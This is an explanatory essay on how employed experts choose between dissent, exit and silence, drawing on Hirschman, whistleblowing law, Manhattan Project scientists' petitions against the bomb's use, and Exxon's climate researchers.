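# Dissent and conformity among scientists employed in hazardous industries

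## What dissent by an employed expert is, and why it is hard

Scientists and engineers who work for a company or a government agency often learn of a danger in its products or plans before anyone outside does, because they run the tests and see the raw results. They also depend on that employer for their salary, continued access to the data and, usually, permission to publish or talk about what they found. An expert who concludes that the employer is making a dangerous mistake must either say so, at some risk, or go along. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, who built the first atomic bombs, faced this choice. So did climate researchers at Exxon, scientists at tobacco and drug companies, and engineers at NASA, at Boeing and in the nuclear industry. In the 2020s, so have researchers at AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable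 general-purpose AI models.

*Dissent* means stating disagreement with an employer's decision or strategy, inside the organisation or outside it. A cook who tells the owner that the new menu will drive customers away is dissenting. *Conformity* means stating or acting on the employer's position, whatever the motive. The cook conforms if he keeps his doubts to himself and recommends the new menu to diners. A waiter who recommends it because he likes it also conforms. Neither term implies that the person is right or wrong.

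### Voice, exit and silence

The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, voice, and loyalty* (1970). *Voice* is speaking up within an organisation one objects to, and *exit* is leaving it. Lowenstein (2025), writing about Hirschman in the *Wall Street Journal*, illustrates both with a restaurant. A diner who tells the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked sends a clear message, which she may ignore. Never coming back sends a stronger but vaguer message, because the owner cannot know whether the hamburger was the reason. Exit also rules out voice later, whereas a customer who complains can still complain again or leave. *Loyalty* is the attachment that delays exit, as when a regular keeps going to the same café for months after the coffee has got worse.

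*Employee Voice Before Hirschman* points out that Hirschman built his formal theory of voice for consumers. An employed expert who leaves loses more than a customer does, giving up an income and, often, the data that made the objection worth hearing. But a former employee can still speak with some authority, so exit need not end voice as it does for a customer. Contracts can prevent this. A *confidentiality agreement* forbids a person to disclose the employer's non-public information, and a *non-disparagement agreement* forbids criticism of the employer even when it rests on public information. If an engineer who has signed both resigns without explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the engineer left because of a danger or for a better salary.

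Many employees neither speak up nor leave. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) use that term for employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems. For example, everyone in an office may know that a project will miss its deadline, while every weekly report to the director shows it on schedule. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account of the same work, they argue that employees stay silent because they come to share the beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and that it changes nothing.

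Their explanation starts with managers, who, like other people, dislike bad news about their own decisions. Managers find such news less credible and more threatening when it comes from subordinates. Some also assume, without saying so, that employees put their own interests first, that those at the top know best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. Managers then ask for little feedback and show annoyance when they get it. Employees notice this, discuss it, and come to share a view of what is safe to say.

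Employees' shared belief that speaking up is risky can be wrong. Someone objects at a meeting and later misses a promotion for unrelated reasons, and word spreads that she was passed over for objecting. Morrison and Milliken think such stories can lead employees to overestimate the risk of speaking up. Managers, in turn, may take the silence as a sign that everyone agrees. Where both happen, nobody at any level knows how many people disagree.

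Staying silent about concerns at work appears to be common. Morrison and Milliken cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. In their own interviews with working MBA students, 85 percent had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. The interviews are weaker evidence than the percentage suggests, because MBA students are not a random sample of employees and a single occasion in a career was enough to count. Neither group consisted of experts on especially dangerous subjects.

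### Four reasons to agree with an employer

Suppose that four chemists all state in public that their company's solvent is safe, each for a different reason. The first took the job because she had read the literature and already thought so. The second arrived with doubts and dropped them when colleagues showed him their test results. The third still has doubts but is afraid to raise them, because he has a mortgage and remembers what happened to the last person who did. The fourth would like to qualify her earlier statements but signed an agreement that forbids it.

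An outsider can seldom tell whether a chemist is silent out of agreement, fear or a legal obligation. People who are afraid have good reason to hide their fear, and an agreement that binds someone to silence may itself be confidential. The chemists cannot always be sure of their own reasons either. Morrison and Milliken describe the strain on an employee who knows of a problem and must act every day as if there were none, a state that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. The employee can relieve it by quitting or by coming to share the employer's view, and that change of view may feel exactly like being persuaded by evidence.

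A unanimous staff is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe. If the company attracts people who already believe in the product, their agreement reflects who applied and can arise without threats from managers. But there is no better basis for inferring that employees who defend their company must be frightened or bought. A second record, such as a private memo that contradicts a public statement, can distinguish the four explanations. So can a change in circumstances, such as when people have another income and no contract to restrain what they say.

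### Wrongdoing and strategy

The best-studied form of dissent is *whistleblowing*. In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), the management scholars Near and Miceli defined it as current or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act. A bookkeeper who tells the tax authority that her firm keeps a second set of accounts is a whistleblower and, in Hirschman's terms, is using voice. Disclosing a danger is also whistleblowing, and US law treats it that way.

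Scholars disagreed about whether a complaint must leave the organisation to count as whistleblowing. Near and Miceli included internal complaints because nobody had yet compared them with external ones, and because any report of wrongdoing may threaten those in charge. They broke the process into four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the activity and whether to punish the person who reported it.

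Even if employees were protected from retaliation, many would probably stay silent. *Retaliation* is dismissal, demotion, exclusion, legal threat or other harm done to someone because they dissented. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees by the Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency that hears their appeals. About 80 percent of respondents put the prospect of getting results among their two most important motives for reporting, and about 40 percent put protection from retaliation there. The order was different when Frances Milliken and two colleagues interviewed 40 employees at knowledge companies. Most had kept some concern from their supervisors, and the belief that speaking would make no difference came only third among their reasons, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence* (2015).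 The two groups answered different questions, however, one about what would move them to report and the other about why they had not.

Near and Miceli also distinguish whistleblowers from members who try to change actions within the organisation's legitimate authority, whom they regard as engaged in some other form of dissidence. Much of what employed experts object to is within that authority.

A chemist at a soft-drinks company might report that a batch contains more lead than the law allows, while a nutritionist there might think that the company should stop selling its drinks to children. The nutritionist is much less likely to find a law that protects her, because she disagrees with a lawful strategy, whereas the chemist is reporting a breach of law. This is true even if her estimate of the harm is many times larger than his and better supported.

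The US rules for federal employees are unusually explicit on the point. Section 2302 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* forbids officials to penalise an employee for disclosing what the employee reasonably believes to be evidence of any of the following:

- a violation of law, rule or regulation
- gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds or an abuse of authority
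- "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety"

A report that the law protects in this way is called a *protected disclosure*. It is protected even if the employee turns out to be wrong, provided that a disinterested observer who knew the same essential facts could reasonably have reached the same conclusion. Neither the employee's motive nor having told only a supervisor disqualifies the report. Officials may not use a nondisclosure agreement to stop such a report from reaching Congress or an inspector general, the official who investigates an agency from within.

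The same section excludes communications about policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority, unless the employee reasonably believes the communication reveals something on the list. In an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, a federal appeals court applied that exclusion under the Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA), the statute behind these rules, and quoted its own 1999 decision in *Lachance v. White*: "The WPA is not a weapon in arguments over policy". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)*, the act covers current and former employees and job applicants in the executive branch. Section 2302 leaves out the FBI, the CIA and other intelligence agencies. Staff of private companies must rely on other statutes, which vary by industry and state.

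The case for drawing the line here is that someone has to decide which products to sell and which risks to run. Near and Miceli grant that an organisation which condones every challenge to its managers' right to decide may slide into chaos. A law that protected all disagreement would also make it hard to remove an employee who refused to accept any decision. But the largest dangers may lie in the strategy itself. If an expert gives a lawful programme a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster within ten years, the danger is substantial, but it is unclear whether a court would call it specific. The exception for danger therefore helps an expert who reports a cracked valve more than one who forecasts a disaster.

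What counts as legitimate also changes over time. Near and Miceli cite firms that once required employees to buy their products, a practice that lost its legitimacy when employees refused to accept it. A strategy that is lawful when an expert objects to it may be an offence twenty years later, but that change doesn't help the expert in the meantime.

### How the cases come to light

The evidence on dissent inside organisations is unrepresentative. Internal memos usually stay private until a lawsuit or an inquiry into a disaster forces the company to release them. Near and Miceli found the same bias in the research of their time, in which most case studies dealt with people who had taken their complaints outside the organisation.

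Famous cases can show how a warning failed, but not how often warnings fail or how often the people who give them are mistaken. In a hypothetical company, engineers write 200 memos about their concerns in ten years. Managers act on 120 of them, another 78 concern faults that never cause any harm, and two come before a fatal accident. The inquiry publishes only those two. A reader of its report would conclude that the company ignores its engineers and that its engineers are always right, but the full file supports neither conclusion.

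Hindsight further distorts accounts of dissent. After an accident, everyone knows which memo mattered, and it seems to be a clear warning of what happened. When it arrived, it was one of many, and its author may have hedged or asked for more tests rather than a halt. To judge the author and the manager who said no fairly, we need to know what each could have known at the time and exactly what the author asked for.

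### Seven questions to put to each case

Near and Miceli, who called the empirical literature sparse, hypothesized that several things might lead an observer to report wrongdoing, including unambiguous evidence, knowledge of where to complain, another job to go to, emotional support and a belief that the report will work. The seven conditions here overlap with theirs and add the employer's own rules, outside help and which side has the burden of proof. They apply to disagreement over strategy as well as to wrongdoing.

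1. Did the expert have *permission to speak*, under the employer's rules and any contract, both inside the organisation and outside it?
2. Did the expert have *a secure livelihood*, in the sense of being able to lose this job and still earn a living in the field?
3. Was there *an independent recipient*, a person or body that could hear the concern and act on it and did not answer to the managers whose decision was in question?
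4. Did the expert have *access to evidence*, and could the expert show it to someone else?
5. Did the expert have *the company of others* who stated the same objection?
6. Was there *outside backing*, for example from a union, a professional society, a legislator or the press?
7. Did *the burden of proof* rest on those who wanted to proceed, so that they had to show that the work was safe before it went ahead?

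## Manhattan Project scientists and the use of the bomb, 1944 to 1954

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project in secret during the Second World War, under General Leslie Groves and with British help. Its sites included Los Alamos in New Mexico, where J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the design of the bomb; the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where physicists had built the first nuclear reactor; and Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where chemists worked on plutonium. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would get a bomb first. As that fear faded, some asked whether they should carry on, and later whether the United States should use the bomb against Japan.

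### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos early in 1944 with the British team under James Chadwick. Some forty years later, in *Rotblat Account*, he recalled a dinner that March at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. The remark shocked him, but he stayed for months more. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989), he said he decided to leave in October, when Chadwick told him the Germans were not working on a bomb.

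When Chadwick passed on Rotblat's request to leave, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos showed Chadwick a thick dossier in which agents accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat used the dates in the story to disprove it, and the intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. According to a 2005 article in The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened Rotblat with arrest if he told his colleagues the reason. He and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

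Rotblat's departure was, in Hirschman's terms, exit without voice. His colleagues thought he was going home for family reasons, so his leaving gave them no cause to reconsider their own work. He could also leave more easily than most of them, because he reported to Chadwick rather than Oppenheimer and could return to Britain. He appears to have been the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds, as Holdren wrote in *Retrospective* after Rotblat's death.

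### The Franck Report and the Scientific Panel

Scientists first organised to object in Chicago. In 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, set up the secret Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Four physicists served as its Scientific Panel: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago project. Compton briefed his staff on the committee's work on 2 June, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* traces a burst of activity in Chicago to that briefing. Seven scientists led by James Franck, a Nobel laureate, finished a report nine days later.

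*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued mainly from what would happen after the war. Physicists elsewhere knew the basic science, so secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years. A larger stockpile would not make the country safe either, because an enemy who struck first could destroy the few crowded districts that held much of its industry. Only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and other countries would hardly trust a nation that had built such a weapon in secret and dropped it without warning. The report therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States could perhaps use the bomb against it if the United Nations and the American public approved.

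They also considered what to do if no agreement was possible. Early use would then be a mistake because it would start the arms race sooner. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. This was a good estimate, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. But this second argument also counts against a demonstration, which would show rivals that the bomb worked. The case for a demonstration on a desert island therefore depended on believing that an agreement could be reached.

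Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to present it to Stimson, but one of Stimson's aides put him off with a lie, according to the Nuclear Museum. Four days later, the Scientific Panel replied to the Interim Committee in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel members reported that their colleagues disagreed with one another and summarised both positions. They sided with those who wanted to save American lives by using the bomb at once, writing that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before it was used, and said they had no special competence in political or military problems. The Interim Committee agreed with them on 21 June, according to the official history published by the US Department of Energy's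 OSTI.

The panel was hardly independent, because Compton, Lawrence and Oppenheimer each ran a laboratory whose work was in question. But they did pass on the case for a demonstration in terms its supporters would have recognised, so the committee knew of the objection when it chose to use the bomb without warning.

### Szilard's petitions

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist on Franck's committee, had helped start the project by drafting the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. By 1945 he wanted to stop the bomb's use on Japanese cities. That spring he gave a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who refused to show it to President Truman. Szilard then wrote a petition. In the first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), dated 3 July, he called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked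 Truman to rule out using them in that phase of the war. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed it.

Szilard sent copies of the petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In his cover letter of 4 July (*Szilard petition, cover letter*, 1945), he admitted that the petition had little chance of changing events, but he thought it important for scientists to put their moral opposition on record. He wrote that Germans who had protested under the Nazis risked their lives and liberty, whereas the signers risked only the displeasure of the people in charge. On the same day, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's science adviser, to ask what Szilard had told him at a meeting in 1943. The historian Gene Dannen, who reproduces the exchange in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (1995), explains that a leaked secret would have let Groves charge Szilard under the Espionage Act. Cherwell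 replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness".

Szilard softened the text to win more support. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, he dropped the phrase about ruthless annihilation. The signers now asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding, but they did not ask for a demonstration.

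Counts of the Szilard petition's signers differ. Howard Gest, a chemist at Oak Ridge during the war, examined the National Archives file many years later. His *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* gives 67 signers in Chicago, the published edition of Szilard's reminiscences gives 68, and Dannen's list from the National Archives copy has 70, including Szilard. People signed on separate sheets, one with only 12 names, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

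Eugene Wigner, another physicist from Chicago, carried the petition to Oak Ridge. Gest and his colleagues there signed their own text, asking the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon before using it without restriction. Gest found 67 signatures on it, and 18 more on a petition dated 13 July. With the 70 Dannen reports for Chicago, the total is about 155. Military authorities stopped the petition's circulation at Oak Ridge, saying it revealed how close the bomb was to completion.

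The petition never circulated at Los Alamos. Edward Teller, whom Szilard had asked to collect signatures, consulted Oppenheimer first. Teller later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure and knew too little about politics. He told an interviewer quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) that he was ashamed of having given in. Gest found that Oppenheimer only dissuaded Teller, although some writers say he forbade the petition outright. Teller's account may be too favorable to himself, since the historian Martin Sherwin, whom Gest quotes, saw evidence that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer all along.

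### Where the petition stopped

Colleagues persuaded Szilard to send the petition through official channels. He handed it to Compton on 19 July in a sealed envelope meant only for the person authorised to open the President's mail. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Oak Ridge district for the Army, and Nichols sent it to Groves on 25 July. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on 1 August, five days before the attack on Hiroshima. Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, put it in the secret file. Gest found the envelope in the archives, roughly torn open.

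Nichols had recommended forwarding the papers to the President "with the proper comments", which he thought would help keep scientists with political opinions within proper channels. Stimson's office decided against it. In a memorandum of May 1946, Captain Gordon Arneson, who kept the Interim Committee's records, gave three reasons: the proper authorities had already settled whether to use the bomb, the scientists had been able to give their views through the Scientific Panel, and Truman was out of the country. The scientists who signed the petition disagreed with the panel, but Arneson treated its existence as a reason to withhold the petition.

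Szilard tried to publish the petition after the bombings, but Groves had it classified again. In a letter stamped secret, an officer told Szilard the likely reason, which was that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The government did not release the petition until 1958.

The signers' later careers are harder to trace. Dannen found two undated lists in the same file, probably from late 1945 and late 1946, on which officials had marked signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and often noted when they left the project. He concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is a reasonable suspicion, but the lists do not record any action against a signer. The Nuclear Museum reports that few signers went on working on weapons. Many could not get a security clearance, while others refused the work on moral grounds, so it is unknown how many lost a job because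 of the petition. Szilard himself fared fairly well, but he was famous, whereas at least 20 of the 70 Chicago signers were research assistants or junior chemists and physicists.

### One poll, two reports

In his letter to Groves, Nichols claimed that the scientists' papers, taken together, generally supported the existing plans for the bomb. He based this partly on a poll that Compton had ordered in Chicago that July. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) describes the poll, which Daniels ran as the laboratory's director. Eight section chiefs showed five options to members of their groups, one person at a time, and each voter put the number of the option closest to their own view in an envelope. About two-thirds of the academic staff voted, excluding two units that Daniels did not poll.

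| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
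| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

An official who wants to show support for using the bomb can add options 1 and 2, as Nichols did in his memoirs when he wrote that 61 percent (92 votes) favoured using it against Japan "in a military setting". Adding option 3 raises the figure to 87 percent, because those voters also accepted full use if Japan refused to surrender. A critic of the bombing can instead add options 2 and 3 and report that 72 percent wanted a demonstration and a chance for Japan to surrender before full use. Adding option 4 raises the share who wanted some kind of demonstration to 83 percent.

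All four totals are correct, and each includes the 69 people who chose option 2. That option had two parts, and whoever reports the poll decides which one to mention. Only 11 percent wanted a demonstration and no military use at all. But the plan that Nichols said the scientists supported included no demonstration. It was closest to option 1, which 15 percent chose.

The ambiguous wording of option 2 adds to the difficulty. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over an empty bay or an attack on an occupied naval base, and supporters of either would have chosen the same option. When Washington asked Compton for his opinion, he answered, "My vote is with the majority", according to JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's history blog. None of the five options had a majority. Compton added that the United States should use the bomb, but no more drastically than needed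 to bring surrender.

### Why Chicago objected more than Los Alamos

Workload partly explains why more dissent came from Chicago than from Los Alamos. Chicago's main task had been to prove that a chain reaction would work and to learn how to make plutonium, and by 1945 it had largely done so. CERN Courier notes that its scientists had time to think about the postwar world. Los Alamos was still racing to finish the bomb. Richard Feynman, who worked there, said late in life that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined.

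Groves insisted that workers be told only what their own jobs required, a policy known as compartmentalisation. Most people on the project did not know they were building a bomb, so they could not have signed a petition about it. The scientists at Los Alamos did know, so ignorance cannot explain their silence. However, the authorities had cut off telephone calls to Los Alamos from Chicago and Oak Ridge, which made it harder for objectors at different sites to find one another.

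The laboratories' leaders probably mattered as much. Compton disagreed with Szilard, but he briefed his staff, ordered a poll and passed the petition on. Franck's standing as a senior scientist protected younger colleagues. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer, whom many of the staff revered, discouraged the one attempt to collect signatures. Rotblat remembered evening meetings there in 1944 where 20 or more scientists discussed politics, including the future of Germany, but generally avoided the bomb. The contrast between the two sites rests on a few recollections, and nobody polled Los Alamos.

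### Whether most agreed, and whether it mattered

Rotblat thought that scientists with moral scruples were a minority and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work. Among those with scruples, the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped that it would save American lives by ending the war, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat based this on conversations, many of them held long afterwards, but the Chicago poll supports his view. In the laboratory where dissent was strongest, 19 of 150 voters opposed any military use of the bomb against Japan. Much of the conformity on the project probably came from agreement or indifference rather than fear.

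Many also doubt that the petition would have changed anything if Truman had read it. The historian Barton Bernstein held that by 1945 the project had too much momentum, and Gest agrees, though he signed the petition. The strongest evidence is the experience of Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy. As a member of the Interim Committee, Bard objected to using the bomb without warning. He then met with Truman and argued that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had considered the question carefully, and the plans went ahead. A petition from scientists Truman had never met was unlikely to persuade him when a senior official had failed to do so in person.

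Truman might even have thought he had met the petition's main request. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, which Japan did not accept. Szilard could have replied that its terms were too vague and that it did not mention the atomic bomb. Truman later told his adviser Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough, but Clifford believed nobody had ever made the full case for one to Truman. Withholding the petition probably did not change the outcome, but it deprived Truman of a chance to hear the objection from people who had built the bomb.

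### After the war

The scientists had more success lobbying Congress. The May-Johnson bill of 1945 would have given the military a large role in controlling atomic energy, and many project scientists opposed it in favor of Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill for civilian control. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, describes how Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, asked the Army to declassify it in January 1946 as part of that campaign. Before its release, censors removed several passages, including some with no technical content. They blotted out one sentence in the original that Wellerstein reads as expressing a fear that unannounced use of the bomb would make other nations see America as "a nascent Germany". Congress passed McMahon's bill that summer, creating the civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

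The bomb was no longer secret, as it had been in July 1945, so scientists could discuss it with reporters and legislators, much as employees of AI developers later spoke out through open letters. During the war they could reach the President only through the Army, but Groves had no authority over Congress. Many could also return to university posts, which made them less dependent on the project. Opposing a bill that needed a majority to become law was easier than trying to halt a military operation already under way, as they had in 1945. They did not achieve the larger goal of the Franck Report, international control of nuclear weapons.

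Oppenheimer, who had discouraged Szilard's petition, became the best-known dissenter of the next decade. He chaired the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists whose job was to advise the Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949 the committee recommended against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead with it.

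In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Nichols, by then its general manager, sent him the charges, which included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his past links with Communists. After a hearing in 1954 the commission voted four to one to deny him clearance, which ended his work as a government adviser. The majority cited defects of character and his associations, and denied that his advice on the hydrogen bomb had counted against him. Many scientists did not believe this, since the advice had been among the charges. But advisers do not seem to have lost their clearance for opposition alone, since Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who had condemned the hydrogen bomb in even stronger terms in 1949, kept theirs.

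## Exxon's climate researchers and the company's public doubt

In the late 1970s Exxon had scientists studying how carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would warm the planet. They told management that the effects could be severe, and they published much of their work. From 1989 the company's leaders argued in public that the same kind of science was too uncertain to act on. When the Chicago physicists opposed a decision, they responded within weeks with a report and petitions. The best-known accounts of the Exxon case describe no comparable protest by its climate researchers, two of whom became prominent climate sceptics.

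### What management heard

In July 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed the corporation's Management Committee on the greenhouse effect. He warned that carbon dioxide could make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years, according to Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes's *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* (2023). Two years later a vice president at Exxon's research company asked Steve Knisely, a summer intern, how warming might affect fuel use. Knisely concluded that the industry might have to leave 80 percent of its recoverable reserves in the ground to avoid doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Inside Climate News reported Knisely's work in *Exxon Confirmed Global Warming Consensus in 1982 with In-House Climate Models* (2015), part of the investigation that made the company's early research widely known.

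By 1981 the researchers accepted that the planet would warm and asked only how much and how soon. Werner Glass, one of the scientists, wrote for a senior vice president that the effects would at first be "well short of catastrophic". Roger Cohen, who directed a theoretical laboratory at Exxon Research, replied that this "may be too reassuring". Because the climate responds slowly, the changes visible in 2030 might be only part of what earlier emissions had already made unavoidable. Cohen thought it "distinctly possible" that the later warming would be catastrophic for a substantial fraction of the world's population. In 1982 he wrote to the corporation's science office that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. He added that outside scientists agreed on this and that Exxon's own results were consistent with it.

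That November Marvin Glaser, an environmental affairs manager, sent a 43-page primer to 15 executives and managers. He wrote that curbing the greenhouse effect "would require major reductions in fossil fuel combustion", but he advised against a rapid move to other fuels because he thought it premature given the scientific uncertainty and the likely cost to the world economy. Knisely had been similarly cautious in 1979. He called the potential problem great and urgent but wanted more research before anyone recommended a major change in energy use.

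These documents contain warnings but little dissent. Cohen disagreed with a colleague about how great the danger was, and neither he nor Glaser asked Exxon to sell less oil. The researchers would have had a clearer reason to object later, when the company's public statements departed from their findings.

### What the scientists could publish

Exxon hired some of its modellers from universities. Brian Flannery came from Harvard in 1980, and Andrew Callegari, a mathematician, from New York University at about the same time. Callegari brought in Martin Hoffert, a former colleague who stayed at the university, as a consultant. Tobacco companies let lawyers control research, but Exxon's modellers published in peer-reviewed journals. Hoffert co-wrote two of the articles, and Flannery wrote a third alone.

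Flannery was also the only industry representative among the 15 scientists who wrote a 1985 volume on climate projections for the US Department of Energy. He and Hoffert estimated in their chapter that the Earth would warm by 1°C between the Industrial Revolution and 2000, and by another 2 to 5°C over the following century. Hoffert told Inside Climate News that the group often talked about the politics of the subject but kept it separate from the science, and that he saw "no agendas".

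The researchers therefore had more freedom than the Manhattan Project scientists, who could not tell outsiders what they were building. But Glaser told recipients of his primer not to distribute it outside Exxon. An outsider could read Flannery's projections in a government report without knowing that an Exxon manager had told executives what those projections implied for oil sales.

### How accurate the projections were

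Supran and colleagues examined 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed publications by Exxon scientists from 1982 to 2014. Only 12 of these, seven internal memos and five published papers, contained a projection of temperature over time that the researchers could compare with observed temperatures. Of the 16 projections in those documents, 12 came from models that Exxon scientists had built or run, usually with academics. Exxon scientists had reproduced the other four from outside researchers.

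The study compares each projection with observed warming from its publication to 2019, or to the projection's final year if that came earlier. In the first test, the three researchers calculated the projected and observed rates of warming per decade. They counted a projection as accurate if the difference between the two rates was within the margin of error, meaning that its 95 percent confidence interval included zero.

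This test can be unfair to a modeller who understood the climate but misjudged how much fuel people would burn. The second test therefore accounts for radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. It divides the warming by the change in forcing and multiplies the result by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If a model projected 1.0°C of warming from 2.0 watts of extra forcing, and the real world warmed by 0.8°C from 1.6 watts, both work out at 1.85°C per doubling, so the modeller overestimated emissions but was right about how the climate responds to them.

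Some documents gave high, low and central versions of one forecast, so the authors counted the results in two ways.

| Test | Accurate, of 16 projections | Accurate, of 12 separate datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Warming per decade | 10 (63%) | 10 (83%) |
| Warming relative to forcing | 12 (75%) | 9 (75%) |

They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no temperature change. A perfect projection scores 100 percent, one with the same error as the no-change forecast scores zero, and one with a quarter of that error scores 75 percent. The 16 projections averaged 67 percent on both tests. Those from Exxon's own models averaged 72 and 75 percent, and 18 academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007 averaged 69 percent. The projection that Black showed in 1977, which he took from outside research, did worst. It predicted too much warming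 and scored below zero on both tests.

Two of the three authors, Supran and Oreskes, have a stake in the argument because they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell fossil-fuel shares. They disclose both. But the team took the projections from public archives and scored them with an established method, so a sceptic can repeat the calculation.

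The larger limitation is that the scores rely on hindsight. An Exxon manager in 1982 could not know which forecasts would look accurate in 2019, but he could know that his staff's estimates resembled those of outside scientists and had a margin of error of about a fifth, which excluded zero warming. The scores support the claim that Exxon knew as much as academics did, but not that anyone there was certain.

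### The turn to public doubt

Exxon laid off much of its research staff in the mid-1980s. These cuts came before the public campaign, so they are weak evidence that the company wanted to silence its climate scientists. Flannery, who had published on warming, kept his job and was later promoted.

In 1988 an internal memo proposed that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the enhanced greenhouse effect. From 1989, Inside Climate News reports, Exxon's leaders repeatedly argued that computer models were too uncertain to be of use in important policy decisions. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, called the models "notoriously inaccurate" in a speech in Beijing in 1997, shortly before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, called them "not competent" in 2013.

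In eleven documents from 1979 to 1985, ten of them internal, Exxon scientists estimated when human-caused warming would become distinguishable from natural variation. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported detecting a human influence on the climate. In 2004 ExxonMobil still maintained that uncertainty limited its ability to make objective, quantitative judgements about the human role.

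Exxon scientists continued their research and co-authored papers with new climate projections in 1994, 1997 and 2003. Most of the projections proved accurate. In 1999, Raymond said that projections of the future climate were based on "completely unproven climate models" or, more often, on speculation.

### What the scientists did

Flannery stayed and became the company's chief scientist. He attended IPCC meetings from the start, and by the early 1990s he was a prominent sceptic. Commenting on the IPCC's 1995 finding in a 1999 paper based on a speech to Exxon's European affiliates, he wrote that "the jury is still out, especially on any quantifiable connection to human actions", although he had quantified that connection himself in 1985.

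In a 2008 essay, Cohen recalled that while at Exxon he had been "well convinced" that the IPCC's case for human-caused warming was very tight. After looking at the research more closely, he found the case "flimsy". He then helped lead a campaign to weaken the American Physical Society's statement on climate change. If his memory was right, he believed the science during years when Exxon was publicly disputing it, and attacked it after he left. Fear of losing his salary could explain his earlier silence but not his later attack, which looks like a real change of mind. Neither he nor Flannery would comment to Inside Climate News.

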